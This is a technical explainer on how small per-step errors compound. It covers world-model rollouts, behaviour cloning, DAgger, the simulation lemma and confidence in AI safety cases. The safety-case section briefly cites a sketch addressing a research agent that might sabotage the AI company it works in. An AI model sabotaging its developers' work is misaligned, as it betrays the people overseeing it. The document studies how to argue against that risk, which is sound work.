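# How small errors add up in safety arguments built from many approximate steps

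## What it means for errors to compound

Errors compound when one approximate step supplies the starting point for the next, or when a conclusion requires many approximate steps to all hold. Many arguments that an AI system is safe rely on a series of predictions, decisions or claims, few of which are exactly right. Even if a developer can show that each step goes wrong only one time in a thousand, the bound on the total error can be negligible or can exceed the worst possible outcome, depending on the number of steps and how they connect.

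### Three chains

A model might predict how a robot arm and the things on a table will move during the next tenth of a second. To look ten seconds ahead, a planning program runs the model a hundred times, so the error that matters is the one in the hundredth prediction. Every run after the first starts from the previous prediction instead of a camera image. If the first prediction puts a cup a few millimetres from its true place, the later ones start from that mistake, and the forecast may show the gripper knocking over a cup that it would have grasped in reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists geometry, velocity and the timing of contact among the quantities in which small inaccuracies accumulate this way, until the predicted future is physically impossible.

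Errors can also compound when an AI system learns by copying a person. Suppose developers record a careful driver and train a system to choose what the driver chose in each recorded situation. A careful driver seldom drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of drifting. One small steering error can take the system into positions for which it has hardly any examples, where it is more likely to err again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process in robots that learn from demonstrations. An early error does harm mainly by making later errors more frequent, so the relevant measure is how much worse the system drives than the person over the whole journey.

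The last chain consists of claims. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through a game in which two AI systems argue over an answer. The case needs four main claims:

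- training has brought the agent close to the best possible play;
- an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases;
- that fraction will not drift past a set limit once the agent is at work;
- the company can tolerate that many mistakes.

The sketch has more than twenty claims, each resting on further claims. The conclusion needs nearly all of them to be true, even though a flaw in one subclaim need not make the next one false. The argument's reliability therefore depends on how likely it is that at least one is wrong.

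### States, policies and models

The robot and the driver both fit a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s from a set S, where a state includes everything about the situation that affects what comes next. A decision-maker takes an action a from a set A, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and the action. A reward r(s, a) measures how well the step went. The model also includes a rule for drawing the first state. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The copy's policy differs slightly from the driver's.

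The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a task, a prediction or a chain of reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task, not of the system attempting it. The term "time horizon", common in AI evaluation, instead means the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a fixed success rate such as 50%.

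One complete run produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂ and so on through step H. Its probability is the probability of the first state multiplied by π(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a) at every step. A small error in either factor therefore enters the product up to H times.

A world model estimates P. Its estimate, written P̂(s′ | s, a), predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. The Shanghai team restricts it to compressed models of the physical world, but the mathematics applies equally to a model of a computer network or a board game. A rollout is a multi-step prediction made by feeding the model its own outputs. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise uses "trajectory" for real interaction and "rollout" for imagined interaction.

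Comparing P̂ with P requires a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = max over events E of |p(E) − q(E)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time are 0.001 apart in total variation (TV) distance. For any two distributions p and q, we can use shared randomness to draw from both at once so that the draws differ with probability exactly TV(p, q), which makes the distance useful for analyzing chains of steps. A world model at a distance of 0.001 from the truth in every state therefore behaves like a perfect model that makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step.

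### What the per-step error measures

The per-step error, ε, is how wrong one step is. Its value is meaningful only if we know how the error is measured and over which situations it is averaged, and authors differ on both.

In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error of a prediction is the distance between the predicted state and the true one, so it has units such as metres. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare whole distributions using the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their 0.002 is 0.001 in total variation distance. For an imitator, ε can be the share of steps at which its action differs from the demonstrator's. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, score a step as correct if the language model updated its previous result properly, even if that result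 was already wrong. An error rate that also counted inherited mistakes would be higher on the same data.

The situations in which error is measured matter at least as much. Lobel and Parr require their limit to hold in every state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, average the imitator's error over the states the demonstrator visits, an average that can be estimated from recordings. These are very different guarantees. An imitator with an average error of 0.001 may err one time in a thousand everywhere, or every time in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the demonstrator's experience. The average gives no information about situations the demonstrator never enters, and the imitator's own mistakes may lead it straight into them. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for the difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on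 and those its own actions lead it into.

In a safety case, the error that matters at each step is usually doubt, which is one minus the confidence in a claim. Doubt is easy to confuse with an error rate that appears inside the claim. If a developer is 95% confident that an agent errs in at most 0.1% of cases, the doubt is 0.05 and the error rate is 0.001, and reducing one does not reduce the other. Buhl and colleagues write their sketch as if each claim were either true or false, but add that a real case would do better to state its claims probabilistically.

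### The chance that at least one step fails

Let E₁ be the event that the first step fails, E₂ the event that the second fails, and so on. The union bound limits the chance that anything fails:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_H)

If each of the H terms is at most ε, the total is at most εH. This bound holds however the failures depend on each other, because adding their probabilities counts any overlap more than once, which can only make the total too high.

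If the steps fail independently, each with probability exactly ε, then all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^H, and

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)^H

The two results are nearly equal when εH is small. If failures are dependent, the true figure can be well below both. For example, if a single hidden cause made either every step fail or none, a hundred steps would be no more likely to include a failure than one step. The expected number of failures would still be εH, but they would all happen together. That can be worse for a safety argument, since a system that tolerates scattered mistakes may not survive a hundred in a row.

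The second formula remains an upper limit even when the steps are not independent, provided that the chance of failure at each step, given no earlier failure, never exceeds ε. Lobel and Parr use this kind of reasoning for world models, with ε as a total variation distance. They follow the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree, and show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^H remains after H steps. Adding up the errors instead gives a total that rises without limit, although the total variation distance between two distributions can never exceed 1.

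Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level. The chance of a flawless run falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps, which is 693 steps for ε = 0.001. They assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the system never corrects itself. They then tested language models on a simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best openly available model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a success rate below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. The error rate per turn rose, partly because the models were working from text that contained their own earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that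 reasoned at length before answering.

If an agent's error rate rises after its first mistake, more goes wrong afterwards, but the chance of that first mistake doesn't change because it depends only on performance before anything has gone wrong. In a review of research on AI agents, Chen and colleagues call independent per-step error "a useful null model", not a confirmed law. They point to agents running a simulated vending business, which usually made a profit but sometimes broke down and rarely recovered. An average over all the runs would describe neither the profitable runs nor the breakdowns.

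### One example in numbers

Suppose the per-step error is ε = 0.001 over H = 100 steps, and each step can add at most 1 to the total loss, which therefore cannot exceed 100. The same ε gives quite different totals depending on how an error affects later steps.

| Quantity | Formula | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error, independent steps | 1 − (1 − ε)^H | 9.5% | 63% |
| Union bound on that chance | εH | 10% | 100% |
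| Linear bound on cost | εH | 0.1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Quadratic bound on cost | εH² | 10 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The linear bound applies when an error adds at most 1 to the total loss and the system then continues as if the error had not happened. The expected loss is then at most ε per step and εH over all H steps, which is a tenth of one per cent of the worst case at either length.

The quadratic bound assumes instead that one error can spoil every step after it. The chance of an error somewhere is at most εH and the damage is at most H steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most εH². Ten times as many steps make this bound a hundred times larger. With ε = 0.001, it reaches the worst case at H = 1,000 and so rules nothing out. The bound is loose because an error at step 60 of 100 cannot spoil the first 59 steps, and later errors cannot spoil steps that are already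 spoiled. If errors occur independently and each ruins the rest of the run, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9 in a hundred-step run and 368 in a thousand-step run, compared with bounds of 10 and 1,000.

A further possibility is that the error itself grows. Return to the robot's forecast and let each prediction add a fresh error of ε, while the motion of the system stretches whatever error is already there by 10%. The error after one step is ε, after two it is ε + 1.1ε, after three ε + 1.1ε + 1.1²ε, and the sum after H steps is

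ε(1.1^H − 1)/0.1

With H = 100 this comes to about 138. The ceiling of 100 does not apply, because this is a distance, not a cost. If ε is a millimetre, the forecast may be off by 138 metres, whereas without the stretching the same hundred errors would add up to at most ten centimetres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general version, growth of order εL^H/(L − 1), where L is the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two states. The error can grow exponentially with H only if L is above 1.

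Later sections explain when each formula applies, which the type of system alone does not determine. The classic form of the simulation lemma, which converts errors in a world model into errors in predicted value, grows quadratically with the number of steps. So does the classic bound for behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded demonstrations without further input from the demonstrator, though Foster and colleagues proved a linear bound under added conditions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as more benign where states and actions are discrete, and cites a proof that in continuous control no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent exponential growth. In safety cases, even errors that simply add can be a problem. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier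 AI safety cases*, found that a fragment with only seven components needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

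## How errors in a model of the world become errors in predicted value

A developer with a world model can estimate how well a policy will do before letting it act in the world, by running the policy in the model and adding up the rewards. The simulation lemma limits how wrong that estimate can be. The policy is the same in the model and in the world, so any difference between the two reward totals comes from errors in the model's transition probabilities or rewards.

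### Exploring an unknown environment

Kearns and Singh proved the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002; conference version 1998) while studying how long an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment before it can settle on a good policy. Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes held only in the limit of infinite experience.

Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once the counts for a state are high enough, the state becomes "known" and is added to a partial model, which represents all unknown states as a single dead end with no reward. The algorithm then computes two plans in this model, one that earns as much reward as possible and one that has the best chance of reaching the dead end. They proved that either some plan confined to the known states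 earns close to the best possible return, or some plan has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent can learn something new.

The simulation lemma determines how accurate estimated transition probabilities must be for a plan's predicted return to be accurate. Kearns and Singh limit the error in each transition probability, and in their proof that limit is proportional to the square of the error allowed in the return. Sampling error halves only when the number of samples quadruples, so the number of visits each state needs grows with the fourth power of the accuracy wanted, and halving the error in the return takes sixteen times as many visits. Lobel and Parr recount that later researchers instead limited the error in the whole next-state distribution, which gives a simpler proof and a better bound.

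### The proof for a fixed number of steps

Suppose the world and the model start in the same state and run the same policy for H steps, with every reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the model's transition distribution P̂ is within ε of the world's transition distribution P in total variation distance for every state and action. Let p_t and p̂_t be the distributions of states after t transitions in the world and in the model, respectively.

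To see how far one more transition can separate them, consider a hybrid that starts from the true distribution p_t and takes its next step with the model. The hybrid is at most ε away from p_{t+1}, because the two start from the same states and their predictions differ by at most ε in each. It is at most TV(p_t, p̂_t) away from p̂_{t+1}, because there the same rule acts on two different starting distributions, and applying one rule to both cannot push them further apart. Adding the two distances gives

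TV(p_{t+1}, p̂_{t+1}) ≤ TV(p_t, p̂_t) + ε

Starting from zero, the distance is therefore at most tε after t transitions.

A gap between distributions limits the gap between expected rewards. The largest possible change comes from moving the misplaced probability from states that pay 1 to states that pay 0, and this changes the expected reward by exactly the amount of probability moved. The reward that follows t transitions is thus off by at most tε. With V for the expected total reward in the world and V̂ for the model's prediction, summing from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives

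|V − V̂| ≤ ε(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

For ε = 0.001, the bound is 4.95 out of a possible 100 when H = 100, and 499.5 out of a possible 1,000 when H = 1,000. If the model's rewards are also off by up to ε_R at each step, the bound rises by ε_R·H.

The H² factor arises as it did in the earlier quadratic bound: there are about H chances to err, and each error affects the rewards that follow it, about H/2 of them on average. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* contains a version for models that lump many states together, which has an H² factor for the same reason. An error in a reward affects only the step on which it occurs, so the total effect of reward errors grows linearly with H.

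### The discounted form

Many problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have no fixed end. Researchers then multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon: at γ = 0.99 it is 100. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. With rewards in [0, 1], the lemma becomes

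|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_T is an L1 distance, twice the total variation distance, which explains the 2 in the denominator.

The usual proof uses the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Let Δ be the largest value error in any state. The immediate reward contributes at most ε_R to it. The model also misplaces up to ε_T/2 of the next state's probability, and since values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), this contributes at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Finally, the model may misjudge the next state's value by up to Δ, which contributes γΔ. Together,

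Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

and solving for Δ divides everything by 1 − γ. The transition term already had one such factor, for the steps after an error, and now has a second, for the repeated chances to make one. This form remains a standard tool: *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, restates it as a step in analysing a learning algorithm.

### The probability of a single event

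Safety arguments often concern one event, such as a catastrophe at some point in the run, and not a reward that accumulates. For these the bound is linear. With shared randomness, the world and the model can run side by side so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. By the union bound they separate at some point in H steps with probability at most Hε. If they never separate, the catastrophe happens in both or in neither, so

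|P(catastrophe in the world) − P(catastrophe in the model)| ≤ Hε

An error at the first step can't affect this prediction more than an error at the last step, because the event counts only once. The same is true of any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole run. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies this argument to a system that simulates each candidate action to the end and then scores the outcome. The bound includes the scoring error only once, no matter how long the simulation is.

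With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the two probabilities can differ by up to 0.1. This bound may be useless for rare events. If the model puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, the bound still allows the true chance to be about one in ten. To support a one-in-a-million claim over a hundred steps with this bound alone, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, used the linear bound to decide what a simulator for testing AI agents should contain. They had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo over chat, on a fixed budget, to build as many USB desk lamps as it could. From the transcripts they built a simulated version of the job, in which another instance of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city. Only the number of lamps delivered by the end counts. They proved that an agent's expected score in the simulator differs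 from its expected score in reality by at most

R_max · Σ E[ε(h, a)]

where R_max is the highest possible score, h is everything that has happened so far, and ε(h, a) is the simulator's total variation error when the agent takes action a after that history. The sum runs over the steps, and each average is over the histories and actions that this agent reaches in reality. Working with whole histories means that the next state may depend on more than the current one. (If R_max itself grows in proportion to H, the square returns.)

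The simulator therefore has to be accurate in the situations the tested agent reaches, which is why Ahmed and Khalil built it from the model's own attempt. They did not estimate the one-step errors, so the bound can't be used to calculate how accurate a score is. Even one component would take a lot of data to measure. Technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, and Ahmed and Khalil calculate that estimating this rate to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 evaluations like the one in Cairo.

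### The tight bound

For long horizons, the standard lemma can give an error bound larger than the highest possible value. Lobel and Parr traced this to the recursion in the lemma's proof, which adds another ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

Their own proof instead uses the share of probability on which the world and the model still agree, at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps. Expected rewards differ by at most ε_R per unit of probability inside it and by at most 1 outside it, so the reward at step t is off by at most

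1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t

This rises towards 1 and never passes it. Discounting and summing gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two bounds for a model with perfect rewards (ε_R = 0) and a total variation error of one per cent per step (ε_T = 0.02).

| γ | Highest possible value | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
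| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | about 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | about 909 |

At γ = 0.9 the standard and tight bounds are nearly equal, because the standard bound is a linear approximation to the tight one and the two agree when errors are small compared with 1 − γ. Just above γ = 0.99, the standard bound exceeds the highest possible value and so rules nothing out. The tight bound always stays below that value, but at γ = 0.999 it still allows the prediction to be wrong by 91% of the full range. The improvement is similar for a fixed number of steps, H. With a total variation error of 0.001, tightening lowers the bound from 4.95 to 4.8 for H = 100 and from 499.5 to 368 for H = 1,000.

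Lobel and Parr also used a two-state example to show that no better bound follows from the same assumptions. In the world, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, state 2 gives 0, and neither state ever leads to the other. The model has the same rewards but moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability ε_T/2 at each step. Starting from state 1, the true value is 1/(1 − γ). The model's value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)), because the error in the transition probability acts like extra discounting. The difference between the two values equals the tight bound for ε_R = 0, and lowering the model's reward in state 1 by ε_R gives the general case.

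The bound is symmetric, so it also holds when the model and reality swap roles, which is the dangerous case. The model then predicts that a good state lasts forever, while in reality there is a one per cent chance of leaving it permanently at each step. At γ = 0.99, the developer expects a value of 100 and gets about 50.

In ordinary problems, the error in predicted value can be much smaller than the worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the actual error with the standard bound in a small engine-replacement problem. Only one of its four state–action pairs has a random outcome, so there is only one probability to estimate. With 25 samples per pair, the average value error over 200 runs was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples per pair, they were 0.036 and 1.02. The bound fell at the same rate as the error but was about 28 times as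 large in both cases. The policy computed from the estimated model was the best one in all 200 runs, even when its predicted value was off.

### Choosing the best policy inside the model

So far the policy has been the same in the model and in the world, and fixed in advance. Developers also use models to find policies. Let π* be the best policy in the world, π̂ the best policy in the model, and G a bound on the value error of either one. The loss from using π̂ in the world splits into three parts:

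V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two are at most G each, so the loss is at most 2G. The model's value estimate may be too low for the policy that is really best, too high for π̂, or, in the worst case, both. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same split for simulators that do not match reality.

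Doubling the tight bound from the table at γ = 0.99 gives 99.5 out of 100, so a one per cent error per step leaves almost no guarantee about how the chosen policy compares with the best one. The factor of two applies only to that comparison. To check whether π̂ will do as well in the world as it did in the model, a developer needs only the last bracket, which is at most G.

A model with errors in its predicted values can also still lead to the best policy if the policies differ enough in value. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* includes a proof that the model's choice is the best candidate if that candidate beats the runner-up by more than twice the value error.

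All this requires G to hold for π̂, which is known only after optimising in the model. Planning tends to select policies whose value the model overestimates, so the model's accuracy on policies chosen for other reasons is weak evidence of its accuracy on π̂.

### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Lobel and Parr assume that the error is at most ε_T in every state and under every policy. No finite test can establish this for a large environment, and a learned model is likely to be poor wherever it had no data. For a given policy, a weaker condition is enough. Start with a run generated wholly by the model and replace its transitions with real ones, one at a time from the beginning. Replacing transition t changes the expected total by at most the H − t rewards still to come, multiplied by the model's average error in the situations that the policy really reaches at that point. Adding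 up the changes gives

|V − V̂| ≤ Σ (H − t) · E[TV(P, P̂) at step t], for t = 1 to H − 1

If the average error is ε at every step, the total is again εH(H − 1)/2, but errors in states the policy never visits no longer add to it.

Jamieson, in a course on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, gives the discounted lemma as an exact equation:

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

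Q is the value of taking a particular action first and then following the policy, I is the identity matrix, and P and P̂ are matrices of transition probabilities (the P̂ inside the inverse also includes the policy's choice of action). The factor (P − P̂)V is the error that one faulty transition causes in the value of what comes next, and the inverse adds up the policy's discounted visits to each situation inside the model. Errors with opposite signs can cancel in this equation but not in a bound that adds up their absolute sizes, which is one reason bounds exceed measured errors.

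The remaining difficulty is that a developer usually has data from some other policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, handle this with a coverage constant, κ. For every policy under consideration, the discounted number of visits to any state–action pair must be at most κ times that pair's share of the data. With rewards in [0, 1], the value error of every such policy is then at most

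γκ/(1 − γ) × the average total variation error on the data

The expression contains two factors of 1/(1 − γ), one written explicitly and one inside κ. A policy makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits in total, so κ is at least that large even if the data match the policy perfectly. At γ = 0.99, if a policy spends a tenth of its visits on a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data, κ is at least 10,000, a hundred times the minimum. If the data don't include the situation at all, the expression gives no guarantee.

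### Changing what the model learns to do

Lobel and Parr's example reaches the tight bound, so sharper analysis cannot improve that bound under the same assumptions. A better guarantee needs a different assumption about the error, and some researchers have changed how the model learns so that it can satisfy such an assumption.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, treated a world model as an imitator whose "action" is the next state. Ordinary training improves the model's one-step predictions from recorded states, and the resulting bound on value error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². In their alternative, the model generates runs under the policy that collected the data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the model's combinations of state, action and next state from the recorded ones, while the model learns to fool it. If the two sets of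 combinations differ by at most ε_m in Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, the model's share of the value error is at most

2√2 · R_max · √ε_m/(1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. At γ = 0.99 the horizon contributes a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

However, the two bounds use different kinds of error. One-step error measures how well the model predicts the next step from real states. The adversarial error compares the situations that arise over whole runs, so it already includes the drift that one-step errors cause, and a model with a small one-step error can have a large adversarial one. The compounding is therefore part of the error that training must reduce, rather than a factor in the formula. This can still help, because adversarial training tries to reduce the drift directly. In tests with 20 recorded trajectories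 per robot and γ = 0.999, the adversarially trained models predicted value more accurately on all three simulated robots.

Xu and colleagues ran those tests with the same policy that had collected the data. For any other policy, their bound has a second term, which depends on how much the two policies differ and grows with 1/(1 − γ)² under either kind of training. They regard that dependence as inevitable. These results therefore best support using such a model to predict behaviour close to that in its training data.

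Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, kept ordinary maximum-likelihood training and changed the planning. When only recorded data are available, their method keeps every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of these models. With K recorded runs and a finite set of candidate models, the chosen policy falls short of a comparison policy by an amount of order

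√(C · Var · L/K) + C · L/K

C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, Var is the variance of that policy's total reward, and L is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of candidate models to the allowed probability of failure. The formula does not include H.

This does not contradict the simulation lemma, because the assumptions remove both sources of the square. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, so, as with a single catastrophe, an error cannot do more damage by happening early. The same transition rule also applies at every step, so longer runs supply more data about it and the model's error shrinks as the horizon grows. The result concerns how much data a learner needs and does not reduce the harm from a given ε. It also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right. If none is, which is called misspecification, the guarantee does not apply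 and more data cannot bring the error to zero.

Dann and colleagues changed the goal of training itself. They look for the model that minimises the largest value error over all policies under consideration:

min over models of max over policies of |V − V̂|

A model trained for general accuracy may use its capacity on details that don't affect reward, such as static on a background television, and leave too little for a rare transition that decides the outcome. To find the policies that expose such gaps, Dann and colleagues define a second decision problem in which the agent moves through the real world and its reward at each step is the model's error there. They prove that the highest total reward achievable in this problem, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the value error of every policy. The constant depends on how sharply values change between neighbouring states. Their algorithm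 sends an agent to collect data where errors are large, retrains the model and repeats.

The new method was tested on five simulated control tasks, with initial data that under-represented difficult regions such as ground contact and joint limits. In those regions, ordinary training gave 1.55 to 2.20 times as much prediction error as the new method. Average error fell on four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 on the fifth, a pendulum. Some of the gain may come from better data rather than the new objective, since the ordinary model learned only from the biased initial set. A separate experiment gave each method a million steps of real interaction, then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting models. Policies from the new method came close to the best achievable reward on all four tasks in that experiment, while those from the ordinary method failed on three.

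## Why copying a demonstrator can fail quadratically, and how feedback makes it linear

The simulation lemma compares how a policy performs in the real world and in a slightly wrong model of it. Imitation instead compares the demonstrator's policy with a slightly different copy in the same world. Small differences can again add up quadratically with the number of steps, but the demonstrator can often reduce the total error by telling the copy what to do in the situations the copy's mistakes lead to.

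Behaviour cloning treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. The standard theory of prediction assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. This is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, because its answer for one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. But a policy's actions affect which states it reaches, so its performance depends on its own distribution of states, while its training used the demonstrator's. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

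### A van that saw only the middle of the road

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. His paper *ALVINN* describes a first version that learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not from a human driver. He already expected a problem with human demonstrations, because the network would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as of accurate driving.

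A later version, which Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, did learn by watching a person drive. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never showed the view from near the edge. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the driver's steering direction to suit the van's apparent new position. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

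This worked because simple geometry gives both the view from a displaced van and the right way to steer from there. In most tasks, developers can't calculate which states a mistake will lead to or how the demonstrator would respond to them.

### The quadratic bound

Let π* be the demonstrator's policy, which we assume for now always picks the same action in a given state, and let π̂ be the learner's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of following π for H steps. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator in the state the demonstrator reaches at step t. The per-step error ε is the average of ε_t over the H steps, and developers can estimate it from recordings kept out of training.

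Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the learner's extra cost grows at most quadratically with the horizon:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + εH²

To see why, let the learner and the demonstrator start in the same state and run side by side, with the same random events happening to both. Until they first choose different actions, they are in the same state, which is therefore a state that the demonstrator reaches. The chance that their first disagreement comes at step t is thus at most ε_t. Nothing is known about the learner's behaviour after that, so it may pay the full cost of 1 at step t and at each of the H − t steps that remain. Adding up the possibilities gives

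J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ Σ ε_t · (H − t + 1), for t = 1 to H

The factor in brackets is never more than H, and the ε_t add up to εH, which gives εH².

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the sum gives a lower figure, εH(H + 1)/2, or 5.05. In *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes for Bagnell's course, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) count only the steps after the slip and get εH(H − 1)/2, or 4.95. But the average error is also 0.001 for a learner that errs at the first step in one run out of ten and never errs on the demonstrator's path after that. Each bad run can then have a cost of 100, so the expected cost can reach 10.

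The bound also holds for a demonstrator who sometimes chooses at random. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved a version in which ε is the average total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's action distributions. The bound on the probability of a single event, such as a crash at some point in the run, is linear in the length of the run, as it is for errors in a world model.

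### A slip with no way back

Suppose a road runs beside a deep ditch. The demonstrator stays on the road and pays nothing. At each step the learner has a probability ε of driving into the ditch, where it pays 1 for that step and for every later one. The first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1, so the expected cost is

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

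For ε = 0.001, this matches the earlier example in which one error ruins the rest of a run. On average, a hundred-step run has about 4.9 ruined steps and a thousand-step run has 368. Few hundred-step runs are close to the 4.9 average, because about 90% have no ruined steps and the rest average about 51.

If the ditch were a strip of grass that the car could drive out of, the learner would do far better. Its error on recordings of the demonstrator would still be 0.001, because tests on recordings measure how often the learner slips but not what happens after a slip.

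The growth can be quadratic even if mistakes are not permanent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. During training the previous output is always correct, but afterwards the system uses its own. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a sequence with two possible outputs, in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs and 284 in 1,000. In very long sequences, about half of all outputs are wrong.

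### Learning from the learner's own states

Ideally, developers would train a policy on the states it will reach, but each round of training changes the policy and therefore those states. Ross and Bagnell's first solution, forward training, uses a separate policy for each step. Developers train the policy for step 1 on the demonstrator's starting states, run it, ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it leads to, and train the policy for step 2 on the answers. Each policy then learns from the states it will face, but a thousand-step task needs a thousand policies, and the method produces nothing usable until the last one is ready.

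Ross and colleagues replaced this with a method that trains a single policy, which they called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
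5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the third step as asking the demonstrator whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done instead. In one variant of DAgger, the demonstrator also makes some of the decisions in the second step, with fewer each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

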